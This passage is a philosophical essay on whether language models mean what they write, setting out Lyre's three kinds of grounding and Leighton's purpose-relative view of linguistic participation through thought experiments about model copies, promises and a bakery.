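The German philosopher Holger Lyre thinks that models can acquire a social history late. In *Understanding AI*, Lyre (2024) distinguishes three kinds of "grounding" that could give meaning to the text a model writes, each of which comes in degrees. Functional grounding depends on how expressions relate to each other, much as a bishop in chess is defined by its diagonal moves. Causal grounding depends on contact with the things the words are about. Social grounding depends on taking part in a community's use of language.

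Lyre concludes that models have a reasonable amount of functional grounding and an indirect causal grounding, since the people who wrote their training texts had contact with the world. He calls their social grounding weak, but thinks it began with human feedback and grows as people include the models in their conversations. He compares this with how children gradually grow into a language community, and in 2024 he put the strongest models at about the level of young children.

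He illustrates the causal side with Papageno, who grows up in a bare room with unlimited books, newspapers, radio and telephone. He says Papageno's situation is essentially that of a language model, and that Papageno could gain more direct contact with the world in stages, by acquiring senses and then a body that can act. But the telephone makes Papageno an odd stand-in for a base model, because someone on the line can tell him that he has misused a word, and he can argue back. With only the books and the radio, he would be much closer to a model in pretraining.

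A thought experiment with two identical copies of a finished model can test the idea of social grounding. A company deploys one copy, and for a year millions of people question it, thank it and argue with it, while the other stays on a disk. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so both copies still have the same abilities at the end of the year. If being included gives a speaker's words more meaning, the first copy now means more by "sorry" than the second, although both would write it in the same places.

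Lyre could reply that the grounding belongs to the model, so both copies share it. Or he could accept the difference and say that social meaning is a status that people can give a speaker, as they give value to paper money. Both replies are reasonable, but neither fits his comparison with children. After a year at nursery, Lena has a place among the other children and can do things she couldn't do before, while the copy in service has gained a place without learning anything.

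### Leighton on participation for a purpose

Another approach is to let the answer depend on why we are asking. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, observes that rival theories of meaning largely agree that speakers coordinate with each other, draw conclusions from what others say, and adjust when corrected. The theories disagree about what else is necessary. Paul Grice required the speaker to intend that the hearer recognize her intention, and Ruth Millikan tied meaning to biological functions, which depend on evolutionary history. Leighton treats such requirements as optional and asks whether each is needed for the purpose at hand.

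He argues that Grice's requirement, for example, is too strict for language in general. A two-year-old who points at a biscuit and says "want" makes herself understood without complicated intentions about intentions. Someone may scribble "It's raining" on paper without meaning to tell anybody, and a passer-by who reads it can still sensibly fetch an umbrella.

On this approach, a speaker's history matters only if the purpose requires it. Lena's duplicate has no evolutionary past, so on Millikan's theory her words may have no content. But the bakery owner, who wants to know how many rolls are left, can still rely on her answer. Leighton thinks that models similarly take part in linguistic practice because they respond to its norms, for instance by correcting themselves when challenged. But he doesn't think they own those norms, which would mean treating what they say as commitments for which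 others can hold them to account.

Suppose Lena promises to cover Tom's shift on Saturday, then falls off her bicycle and forgets the whole week. She can still make and understand promises as well as ever, but she doesn't know she made this one. The duplicate, who appeared in the yard after the promise and before the accident, remembers it. The duplicate may be more likely to turn up on Saturday, but Lena is the one who owes Tom a shift, although he will probably excuse her. Leighton's approach handles both the question of who will turn up and the question of who owes the shift sensibly, because only the second is about the past.

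This doesn't settle the dispute with Habermas, who wanted to explain how people become able to answer to one another, which requires them to own their commitments. But even here, Tom needs to know about the promise, not Lena's childhood. Suppose the bakery used the same model for a year and kept a record of its commitments that neither the model nor the developer could quietly delete. The staff could then check whether the model had kept them, wherever its abilities had come from.
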